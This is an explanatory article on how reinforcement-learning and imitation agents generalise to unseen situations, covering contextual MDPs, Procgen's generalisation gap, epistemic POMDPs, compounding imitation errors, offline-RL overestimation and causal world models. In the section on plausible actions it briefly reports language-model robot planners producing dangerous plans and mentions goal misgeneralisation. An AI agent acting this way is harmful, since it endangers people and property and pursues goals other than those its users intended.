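# How Learned Agents Generalise to Unseen Situations, and How to Judge Whether Their Actions Are Plausible

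## What counts as an unseen situation and a plausible action

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. Examples include a program that plays video games, the software that controls a robot arm, and a language model that carries out a list of errands on a computer. Most agents now learn by deep learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the weights of a large neural network until its outputs do well in the training situations. The agent then has to act in situations that were not in its training, such as a new kitchen, a new game level or an instruction worded in a new way. Generalisation is how much of its competence the agent keeps in these new situations.

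The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In Heist, a small video game, the player collects coloured keys, opens locks and reaches a gem at the end of a maze. The state is everything about the game at one moment, including the positions of the player, keys and locks. At each step the agent chooses an action (left, right, up, down), the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The reward in Heist is 10 for reaching the gem and 0 otherwise. One attempt at the maze is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, usually by giving each action a probability. Many robot policies learn by copying human demonstrations instead of from rewards, but the same terms apply to them.

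Formally, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function R, a distribution p(s₀) over starting states, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return. Real agents seldom see the whole state (a camera shows the cupboard door but not the plates behind it), so a common variant adds an observation function, which maps the state to what the agent receives.

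### Contexts

An MDP describes one environment. For a long time researchers trained and tested agents in the same environment, so their tests did not measure how well an agent would do in a new one. To talk about new environments, they needed a way to describe a family of them. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor considered a website whose visitors behave differently depending on traits such as age, location and device, which stay fixed during a visit. They called this fixed background the context.

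*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) built the idea into a framework based on contextual MDPs, which later work still uses. A contextual MDP is an MDP with a set C of contexts and a distribution p(c) over them. The context stays constant within an episode, and each context on its own gives an ordinary MDP. The context can change the starting state, the dynamics, the reward or what the agent observes, but not the set of actions. In medicine, each patient is a context, since patients react differently to the same treatment. For a self-driving car, the context includes the town, the weather, the road surface and the destination. The car knows its destination but has to infer the road's grip from how the wheels behave.

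An unseen situation is a context that did not occur in training, or a new state within a familiar context, such as a cup lying on its side for the first time in a kitchen the agent was trained in.

In the task that Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot policy transfer, an agent learns from a limited amount of interaction with a set of training contexts. Its performance is then measured as its expected return over a set of test contexts, with no practice there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this lack of practice to distinguish the task from transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, which usually allow several episodes of adjustment in the new context. A policy with a memory may still adapt within a single episode, as when a robot feels a drawer stick and pulls harder.

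### The Procgen protocol and the generalisation gap

The usual example is Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, including Heist, that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, which determines the layout, the artwork and where things appear. The seed is the context, and each game is one contextual MDP. In the easy setting, the agent trains on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and is tested on levels drawn from all those the generator can produce. The hard setting has 500 training levels and 200 million steps. Some researchers exclude the training levels from the test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on the first 200 levels and tests on higher-numbered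 ones. Excluding them should hardly change the result, because the supply of levels is practically endless.

The generalisation gap compares the two scores. Write R(π, C) for the average return of policy π over the contexts in C. Then

gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts).

Here is an invented example with three policies for the same game.

| Policy | Return on training levels | Return on new levels | Gap |
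|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| B, trained | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| C, random moves | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

Policy C has the smallest gap but plays the worst. It learned nothing from the training levels, so it has no advantage on them, and both columns estimate the same quantity. A random policy can show a gap only if one set of levels happens to be easier than the other. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, checked this on eight Procgen games and found that the random policy's two scores never differed by more than 0.4 points.

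In the same measurements, Keshari's trained Heist agents averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones after 25 million steps. Random play scored 3.15 on the same new levels, so no measurable skill had carried over. Without that baseline, the agents' scores would suggest that they had kept a bit under half of their skill.

The score of a policy that outputs probabilities can depend on whether it samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. In the game Miner, after 8 million training steps, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when sampling and 0.60 when taking the most likely action, while random moves scored 1.17. The same weights can therefore score well above chance or below it, depending on an evaluation setting that most of the codebases in Keshari's audit never specify explicitly.

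Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, which seems right. Of the policies in the table, A is the better choice for new levels of this game, despite its gap. B's advantage is that its training score accurately predicts its later performance, which matters more when falling short of expectations would do more harm or when the eventual setting differs from the test.

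### Ways of being new

Procgen tests the mildest kind of novelty, because its new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. Even so, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Outside games, the source itself often changes. A robot policy trained in simulation and then installed in a real arm faces light, friction and cables that no further sampling from the simulator would have produced. In general, a case can be treated as a new sample if the training source would eventually have generated it, and as out of distribution otherwise.

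Unseen situations can be divided more finely when someone can measure and set the factors that make up a context. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which friction and gravity never vary together during training. Either one ranges from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1.

- Friction 0.7 with gravity 1 lies inside the training range. It is a new sample from the same source.
- Friction 0.2 with gravity 1 goes beyond anything in training on one factor. This is extrapolation.
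- Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 combines two values that the policy has met separately and never as a pair.

New combinations matter because they make up so much of ordinary life. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a block-stacking agent that has mastered the basics and might build known blocks into a new arrangement. Building a taller tower than any in training is different because it goes beyond the training range. They expect such extrapolation to be harder than interpolation, and hardest where the factor has no natural order, as with a type of object the agent has never seen. Standard reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect success in such cases.

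Procgen does not let researchers distinguish interpolation from extrapolation, because its seeds have no structure. Level 4,017 is no further from level 12 than level 13 is. This is Kirk and colleagues' main criticism of benchmarks built purely on generated levels. Controlled settings avoid the problem. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses separate test sets for interpolation and extrapolation.

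Robotics needs a further distinction, because a robot's task can change in appearance, wording or the movement it requires. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from the instruction "put carrot on plate". A differently coloured table changes only the image, while "put the orange object on the plate" changes only the wording. A heavier carrot may look the same but need a different grip. Replacing the carrot with a courgette changes the image, the wording and the movement.

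### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No training method can improve generalisation everywhere, as a toy case shows. An agent has trained in corridors that end in two doors, where a blue sign has always marked the door with the prize. A new corridor has a purple sign on the left door and no sign on the right. In one family of environments, purple also marks the door with the prize. In another, it marks the empty room, and the prize is on the right. The training corridors are identical in both families, so a given method arrives at the same policy in both. Suppose this policy goes left with probability q and the prize is worth 10. Its average reward is 10q in the first family and 10(1 − q) in the second. These add up to 10 whatever q is, so any method that does better in one family does worse in the other by the same amount.

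Kirk and colleagues make the general point by analogy with the No Free Lunch theorems, which state that no single algorithm does well on all problems without strong assumptions. The usual reply is that nobody needs to solve all problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks tend to favour solutions that fit this structure. This is a good reply, but it relies on an assumption about what the training and test situations have in common, which can be false for a particular robot in a particular building.

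Close similarity between environments does not guarantee that an agent can efficiently learn to generalise across them. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, studied environments that have nearly the same rewards and transitions and share a policy that is nearly optimal from the starting state. They proved that finding a policy that generalises across such environments is intractable in the worst case, even when each environment is easy to solve by itself. They also proved that efficient generalisation is possible when transitions are deterministic and the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state. These are worst-case results, so ordinary environments such as kitchens may be easier.

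### Three tests of a plausible action

Return is averaged over episodes, but a person deciding whether a robot should go ahead with a particular plan has to judge that plan before the outcome is known. An agent's course of action is the action or sequence of actions it works out for a situation, and a plan is a course of action that the agent states in advance. A course of action is plausible if it passes three separate tests: it is feasible if the agent can carry it out, effective if it is likely to reach the goal, and intended if it serves the goal and respects the limits that people meant. This working division is useful for sorting failures, but published evaluations draw the lines differently.

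Infeasibility is the flaw people most often miss in plans that look sensible. For example, a robot with one gripper might plan to put the milk away by picking it up, opening the fridge and setting it on the shelf. The plan fails at the second step because the gripper holding the milk cannot also open the door. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of robots that run on large models, explains that plans written in ordinary language often rest on general experience rather than the actual surroundings. One of its examples is a proposal to stack a large box on a small ball.

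A plan can also fail by being feasible but ineffective. If a robot mops up a spill with a cloth that is already soaked, every movement succeeds but the floor stays wet. Language models produce such plans too. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) reports that 58.3% of the invalid plans it examined broke a rule of the task by the first action, and that even the invalid plans that kept to the rules rarely got closer to the goal. Judging plans by feasibility alone can therefore be misleading. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), smaller models appeared to write more executable household plans than larger ones, but in most cases they had ignored the request and copied the example plan, which was for a different task.

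Suppose a robot is asked to clear the dinner table and tips the plates, the leftovers and a child's homework into the bin. Its plan was feasible and effective, but the result isn't what anyone wanted. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) measured a similar problem in 23 language models acting as robot planners. The most capable planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous on 28.7%. A model that plans well can evidently still fail the third test. A related failure, goal misgeneralisation, occurs when a policy acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

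A run can also reach its goal after an illegal step, so *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) scores executability and goal achievement separately. Anyone who relies on a verifier, meaning anything that scores candidate plans, therefore has to know which test the score reflects. Effectiveness is also a matter of how likely a plan is to succeed. A good plan can fail because someone has just locked a door, and a bad one can succeed by luck, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the plan was plausible when the agent made it.

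Sometimes no course of action counts as plausible. If the goal cannot be achieved, the agent should recognise this and decline, but the systems in the same 2026 evaluation rarely did so.

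## Why unseen situations are harder for agents than for predictors

An image classifier that fits a large enough training set will usually make few errors on new photographs, provided they come from the same source as the training photographs. Fitting a large training set works less well for agents. An agent acts many times within one situation, and each action changes what it faces afterwards, whereas a classifier's answer has no influence on the next photograph.

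### Ignored uncertainty

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which finds the otters in 95% of zoos, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. The robot can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so peeking is the worse strategy in all of them and reinforcement learning teaches the robot to use the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads only 80% of them correctly, it fails four times as often as a robot that peeks.

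The map contains the answer, so nothing about the zoo is hidden. The robot lacks a reliable way of reading new maps, and it cannot fully learn one from a limited number of training zoos. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing knowledge as if it were a hidden part of the environment. They use a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose full state the agent cannot see. Let P(M) be a prior probability distribution over the environments that might be the true one, and let D be the evidence from the training contexts. Updating P(M) on D gives P(M | D). In the *epistemic POMDP*, each episode starts by drawing an environment M from P(M | D), and the agent acts in M until the episode ends. The agent sees the ordinary states of M, but not which M it is in. Each M covers all contexts, so in the example it is a complete rule for reading zoo maps, not a single zoo.

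Proposition 5.1 of the paper concerns the case where the true environment really is a draw from the prior. Then, for any policy π,

J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ].

The left side is the policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at test time, so the policy that generalises best is the optimal one in the epistemic POMDP. Standard training looks for the best policy in the training contexts, as though D left no uncertainty. The proposition follows almost directly from the definition, and nobody knows the right prior for, say, kitchens. But the proposition is useful because it lets us apply known facts about POMDPs to generalisation. In particular, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to act partly at random.

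A guessing game shows how much this can matter. An agent sees a picture and must name its label. Each wrong guess brings a penalty of 1, after which the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to ten times. From its training, the agent knows only that the label is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

| Strategy | Cost if A is right | Cost if B is right | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
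| Always guess A | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Sample A or B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 1.0 |
| Guess A, then B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

With a single guess, always saying A would be optimal, because it is wrong 40% of the time while sampling is wrong 48% of the time. So the best rule for a predictor is the worst of the three for an agent that can try again. Sampling does no better than tossing a fair coin before each guess, which also averages about 1 wrong guess. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy uses probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, or roughly 55% and 45%. This lowers the average only to about 0.98 wrong guesses. Nearly all of the remaining improvement comes from remembering that A has already failed.

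They ran this game on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with ten labels. Their agent learned by deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, from 10,000 pictures and had up to 20 guesses for each. On new pictures, whenever its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of guesses. They compared it with a version that guessed at random after a first mistake and an agent that went through the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but the original agent did worst on new pictures. The theory predicts this result because an MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, so a method that treats the training pictures as the whole MDP does not need to learn a second guess.

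An agent should act randomly only where it is unsure, because randomness elsewhere leads to mistakes. Suppose a path forks ten times, the goal lies at either the far left or the far right, and a failed attempt returns the agent to the start. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and keeps to it, which reaches the goal in half of its attempts. If the policy also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, its success rate falls to 19%. Ghosh and colleagues use a tree of this kind to prove that adding randomness equally everywhere can be almost as bad as moving entirely at random.

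Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), approximates this with several policies, four in the main experiments. Each policy trains on its own random resample of the training levels, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy. To combine the policies, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each with probability 0.5. If both go left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy.

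*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives the scores on new Procgen levels after 25 million training steps. LEEP builds on the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

| Game | PPO | PPO with memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

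Only the gain on Maze is clearly large. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a significant gain on Dodgeball, which these figures do not show. On Heist, LEEP scored 3.73, not far above the 3.15 for random moves in Keshari's 2026 measurements. In theory the best policy needs a memory, yet adding one to PPO hardly helped. Rahme's memory network could identify the current training level with more than 99% accuracy. This left almost no uncertainty during training, so the policy never had to learn to use its memory to resolve it.

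LEEP picks more or less at random among its members' suggestions when they disagree. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, replaced this with deliberate exploration. They trained a separate policy whose only reward was for reaching states unlike those it had already visited in the episode. With 200 training levels of Maze, this policy scored 1.7% lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 38.8% lower for a policy trained on the game's own reward. Their method, ExpGen, follows an ensemble of policies trained on the game's reward when they agree and explores when they do not. It solved 83% of new Maze levels, against 66% for the best earlier method, and 74% of new Heist levels, where its average score of 7.4 was far above chance.

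These gains depend on mistakes during exploration doing little harm. A wrong turn in a maze wastes a few steps, but a robot that tries different grips on a wine glass may break it. When a mistake could do damage, disagreement is more useful as a signal to stop or ask for help.

An agent with this fault tends to repeat an action that has just failed, and often does better when it samples its actions than when it takes the most likely one. Keshari's Miner agents, which did far better on new levels when sampling, fit the pattern. A policy can get stuck for other reasons too, so this behaviour suggests the fault but doesn't prove it.

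### Compounding errors in imitation

Many robot policies learn by behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on demonstrations. The policy learns to predict the expert's action in each state that the expert visited. If it errs with probability e per step in those states, and errors don't affect which states come later, it will make eT errors on average in an episode of T steps. But an error can take the robot into a state that the expert never visited, and e doesn't measure how often the policy errs there. In the worst case, it errs at every step from then on.

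The probability that the first error happens at step t is at most e, and from that point it can cost at most T − t + 1. Adding this up over all steps gives

eT + e(T − 1) + … + e = eT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the cost without after-effects is 1, while this bound is 50.5. The exact expected cost is about 37 if the chance of a first error is the same at every step and the agent never recovers. Doubling the episode to 200 steps raises the cost without after-effects from 1 to 2, but it raises the cost without recovery from 37 to about 114.

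*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound in the looser form eT² and points to problems where the growth in T really is quadratic. It also shows the effect in a racing game where a badly steered kart falls off a track floating in space. A human drove laps, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering from the game's images. Giving it more human laps did not reduce its falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and none of them showed how to get back from the edge.

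Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. First, a policy learns from the expert's demonstrations. This policy then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. A new policy learns from all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The training set therefore comes to include the states that the learner's own errors produce. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

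DAgger's extra cost over the expert is guaranteed to be at most about uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with the episode length T. Here ε is the error rate that the best available policy can achieve on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 3, the bound is about 3 plus the constant. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, however, u is as large as T and the bound again grows with the square of T. DAgger also needs an expert who can choose the right action in states that the expert would never have entered. A planning program can do this easily in a simulator, but a person watching a robot will find it tiring.

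*Is plain imitation really that bad?* Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the usual analysis makes it look worse than it is. They train the policy with log loss, which penalises it by the logarithm of 1/p when it gave probability p to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. If the expert is deterministic and the set Π of policies that the learner can represent contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall in return is at most

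8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear directly, but if each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly with the length of the episode, not quadratically.

This is because Foster and colleagues bound the chance of any deviation during a whole episode, instead of the error rate per step. In the example above, an error rate of 0.01 per step means a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. If there are instead enough demonstrations to reduce the chance of any error in the episode to 1%, the expected number of failed steps is at most 1, even if an error makes all 100 steps fail. With log loss, the number of demonstrations needed for this does not depend on the episode length T if the policy uses the same parameters at every step,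 as nearly all neural policies do. Under these conditions, an interactive method such as DAgger cannot improve on plain imitation across all sets of policies.

This reply is good, but it holds only under certain conditions. If the policy uses separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth with episode length returns. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². And if no policy available to the learner matches the expert, some error per step remains however much data the learner has, and this error can again multiply with the length of the episode. This last problem probably applies to the kart, because its controller was a linear function of a tiny image, and the human driver surely did not steer by such a function. In their own experiments, Foster and colleagues ensured that a matching policy was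 available by giving the imitator the same network architecture as the expert. The imitator's shortfall then barely changed with episode length in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but it grew in a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

Robots raise a further difficulty because their commands are real numbers. A policy can choose the same chess move as the expert, but it will never reproduce a joint command exactly, so some error is present at every step. The effect depends on whether the system magnifies that error. A deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 10% per step practically vanishes.

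Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away without any correction from the robot. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has its own expert, and each expert's way of correcting errors would destabilise the other system. A policy that sent no commands would be stable in both, but it would not imitate the expert. So a smooth, deterministic policy that copies the demonstrations well must destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy they tried.

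This is a worst case, and the walking task of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions but shows no such growth. Still, the worst case helps explain two common practices in robot learning. One is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before taking a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth when the system is stable by itself. Robot arms often meet this condition, because a low-level controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position. In such systems, frequent feedback from an imperfect policy can do more harm than good, but a robot in the middle of a chunk will not respond if someone moves the cup.

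The other habit is to disturb the expert with small random pushes during a demonstration. The pushes lead to slightly wrong states, and the recording then shows how the expert corrects them. This method doesn't require repeated rounds of questions to the expert. Zhang and colleagues proved that it avoids exponential growth in error when the expert keeps the system stable, even if the system would be unstable without the expert. In their tests on a simulated humanoid, adding simple noise worked reliably, while DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed so badly. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error if it sees only the expert's undisturbed demonstrations.

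One can check whether errors are compounding by comparing the policy's error on held-out demonstrations with its success in complete rollouts. If the error is low but rollouts fail, and fail more often the longer they last, the policy is probably leaving the states covered by its training data. More demonstrations of the same kind are then unlikely to help much, but recordings of how to recover from mistakes may.

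### Overrated actions in logged data

Offline reinforcement learning starts from a fixed log of actions and rewards, such as a year of driving records, and tries to find a better policy than the one that produced the log. It cannot try anything out. Most methods estimate a function Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. If the log contains a step from s to s′ with reward r, the standard update moves Q(s, a) towards

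r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 and the maximum runs over all actions a′. Many of these may never have been taken in s′ or anything like it. For them, Q is only the network's extrapolation.

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten has an expected value of about 1.54, because taking the maximum selects the action with the highest error. A predictor estimating the value of one given action would not have this problem. The agent's update then passes this excess on to earlier states. If every round of updates adds fresh noise of the same size and γ = 0.99, the estimated value climbs towards 1.54/0.01 = 154, although every action is still worth 0.

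An agent that can practise corrects such mistakes: it tries the overrated action, receives 0 and lowers the estimate. An agent that learns only from a fixed log can't try the action, so the mistake stays. Suppose one action appears in the log so often that its value of 1 is known almost exactly. Nine others never appear, are truly worth 0 and again have estimates with unit noise. The probability that at least one of the nine looks better than the logged action is about 79%, so the agent will usually choose an action it has no data on over one that the data show to be good.

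Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), limits the agent to a few candidate actions, proposed by a generative model that learns which actions the log contains in similar states. A second network can adjust each candidate slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. In the example, the model would hardly ever propose the nine unlogged actions, so the agent would usually choose the action worth 1.

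*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) leaves all actions available but changes their estimates. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

α · ( log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log) ),

averaged over the log, where the sum runs over all actions and a_log is the action actually taken. The first term is close to the largest Q-value in the state, so reducing it pushes down whichever actions currently look best. The second term holds up the logged action. With a large enough weight α, the estimated value of the learned policy becomes a lower bound on its true value. As a crude illustration, subtracting 2 from the estimates of the nine unlogged actions reduces the probability of choosing one of them from 79% to about 1%.

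Both methods can make the agent miss good actions that are not in the log. If one of the unlogged actions were truly worth 2, BCQ would almost never propose it, and after the subtraction the action's estimated value would exceed 1 only 16% of the time. Both methods keep the agent close to what the log shows, which is of limited help in a situation the log does not cover.

Offline reinforcement learning does not eliminate compounding errors either. The 2025 lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues depends on the form of the final policy, not on the algorithm that produced it, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning from expert data alone, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and deterministic.

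The usual sign that an agent overrates actions is that it predicts a much higher return than it achieves. Other warning signs are estimates that keep rising during training while the achieved return stays flat or falls, and a policy that favours actions that are rare in the log.

The epistemic POMDP explains why an agent should sometimes avoid untried actions and sometimes, as in the guessing game, try B as soon as A has failed. One of the examples in Ghosh and colleagues amounts to two levers, one with a reward of 1 per pull and the other with a reward of −2, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. A single pull loses 0.5 on average, so an agent with one pull should leave both levers alone. An agent with ten pulls and a memory should try one lever and switch if it is the bad one. Its total reward is 10 if it picks the good lever first and 7 if it doesn't, an average of 8.5.

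## What an agent must have learned about its environment in order to adapt

An agent facing the two levers can recover from one bad pull. But an agent often has to choose well on its first attempt in a changed environment, when it can rely only on what it has already learned. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind identify knowledge that such an agent must have, one for changes to the environment and the other for new goals in an unchanged environment.

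### Causes and interventions

Suppose a storeroom has a heater and a fan. Records show that both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, and each runs alone 10% of the time. The heater may control the fan through an unreliable relay, or the fan may likewise control the heater. Longer records would not show which wiring the storeroom has, because both produce the same percentages.

The difference appears when a technician forces the fan on or off. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. The chance that the heater is on then depends on the wiring.

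| Wiring | Fan left alone | Fan forced on | Fan forced off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater-led | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fan-led | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A causal model contains the information needed to fill in this table. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. In the heater-led wiring, the probability of a combination is P(heater) · P(fan | heater). To predict what happens when the technician forces the fan on, we remove the factor P(fan | heater), set the fan to "on" and leave P(heater) unchanged.

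A robot must decide whether to put on a heat shield before it enters. It can't see either device, and its choice affects neither. Compared with no shield, wearing one gains 3 points if the heater is on and loses 2 if it is off. If the heater is on with probability p, the expected gain is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2. When the technician forces the fan off, this is 0.5 in the heater-led wiring and −1 in the fan-led wiring, so the robot should wear the shield only in the heater-led wiring. A robot that has learned only from the undisturbed records cannot do well in both. Even if it chooses at random with the best possible odds, its expected score in one of the wirings will be at least a third of a point below that of the best choice. The corridor with the purple sign posed a similar problem, but here we can identify exactly what the robot hasn't learned, which is the direction of the arrow between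 the heater and the fan.

### Adapting to changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They showed that if an agent's expected payoff stays close to the best possible (low regret) under a large enough set of interventions, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it.

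The set consists of local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are fixing the value, moving an object 10 centimetres to the left, and swapping "on" and "off". The set also includes mixtures, in which chance decides between several interventions, and changes that hide some of the agent's inputs. The agent knows which change has happened, like a doctor who moves to a new ward and knows what treatment the patients there have already had. The conclusion also covers agents that can cope without this information, because they could cope with it by ignoring it.

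The proof needs three assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which does not influence anything in the environment that affects the payoff.
- The best policy depends on how probable the different states of the environment are. Otherwise one policy would be best everywhere, and the agent could use it without knowing anything about the environment.
- The probabilities and payoffs are not one of a few finely tuned exceptions. For example, a variable might change how much the payoff varies but not its average, and then no choice would ever depend on it. Such exceptions have probability zero if the settings come from any smooth distribution, so the theorem holds for "almost all" environments.

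The idea of the proof is to find the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the technician forces the fan on, and an observer wants to work out p, the chance that the heater is then on. The shield is the better choice in both wirings, so this choice alone reveals little. The observer therefore adds a second intervention that forces the fan on and the heater off, in which case the shield is a mistake. The first intervention happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The shield's expected gain is then

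q(5p − 2) − 2(1 − q) = 5pq − 2,

which is zero at q = 2/(5p). This is the critical mixture. An optimal robot goes without the shield when q is lower and uses it when q is higher. A robot that switches at q = 0.8 must be acting on p = 0.5, which fits the heater-led wiring, while one that switches at q = 0.5 must be acting on p = 0.8.

The observer needs to know the payoffs and the list of variables, but has to watch only the robot's choice, not the heater or the fan. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works backwards through their chain of causes. It recovers every arrow and probability among the variables that influence the payoff, including those that matter only through what the agent observes. It recovers nothing about the other variables. In the heater-led wiring, for instance, the robot doesn't need to know how reliably the fan responds to the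 heater.

If the robot is allowed some regret, the switching point is less precise. In the heater-led wiring, a robot with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between q = 0.76 and q = 0.84. The observer would then estimate p to be between 0.48 and 0.53, still far from the 0.8 of the fan-led wiring. In general, for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. The procedure may miss weak causal effects, but it does not add arrows that don't exist.

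Richens and Everitt tried a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever both decisions were within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions, the procedure identified the arrow's direction correctly in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They constructed these agents to satisfy the regret bound, so the test shows how much can be learned from such an agent's choices, but not whether trained networks satisfy such a bound.

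Conversely, with an accurate causal model that includes all the common causes, one can calculate the best policy for every intervention of this kind and for any payoff that depends on the same variables. If the model has small errors, the resulting regret is at most proportional to them. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses a causal model in this way, representing changes in the environment as interventions on the model. An agent that doesn't know which change has happened maintains a joint probability distribution over the possible changes and states.

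The theorem assumes that the agent makes a single decision that does not influence its environment, which suits a classifier but not a robot that moves things around. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such agents, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites a later paper on this case, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even under Mediation*. The theorem also requires low regret under interventions on every variable, a stricter standard than anyone would set for a household robot. An agent that copes with fewer kinds of change may need only part of the causal model.

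The theorem implies that if the training data and the learner's built-in assumptions do not determine the direction of a causal arrow, no training method can guarantee good behaviour under changes for which that direction matters. More records of the undisturbed storeroom would not help, just as more human laps did not keep the kart on its track, but a few records of what the heater did while someone was forcing the fan would, even without payoffs.

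### Reaching many goals in one environment

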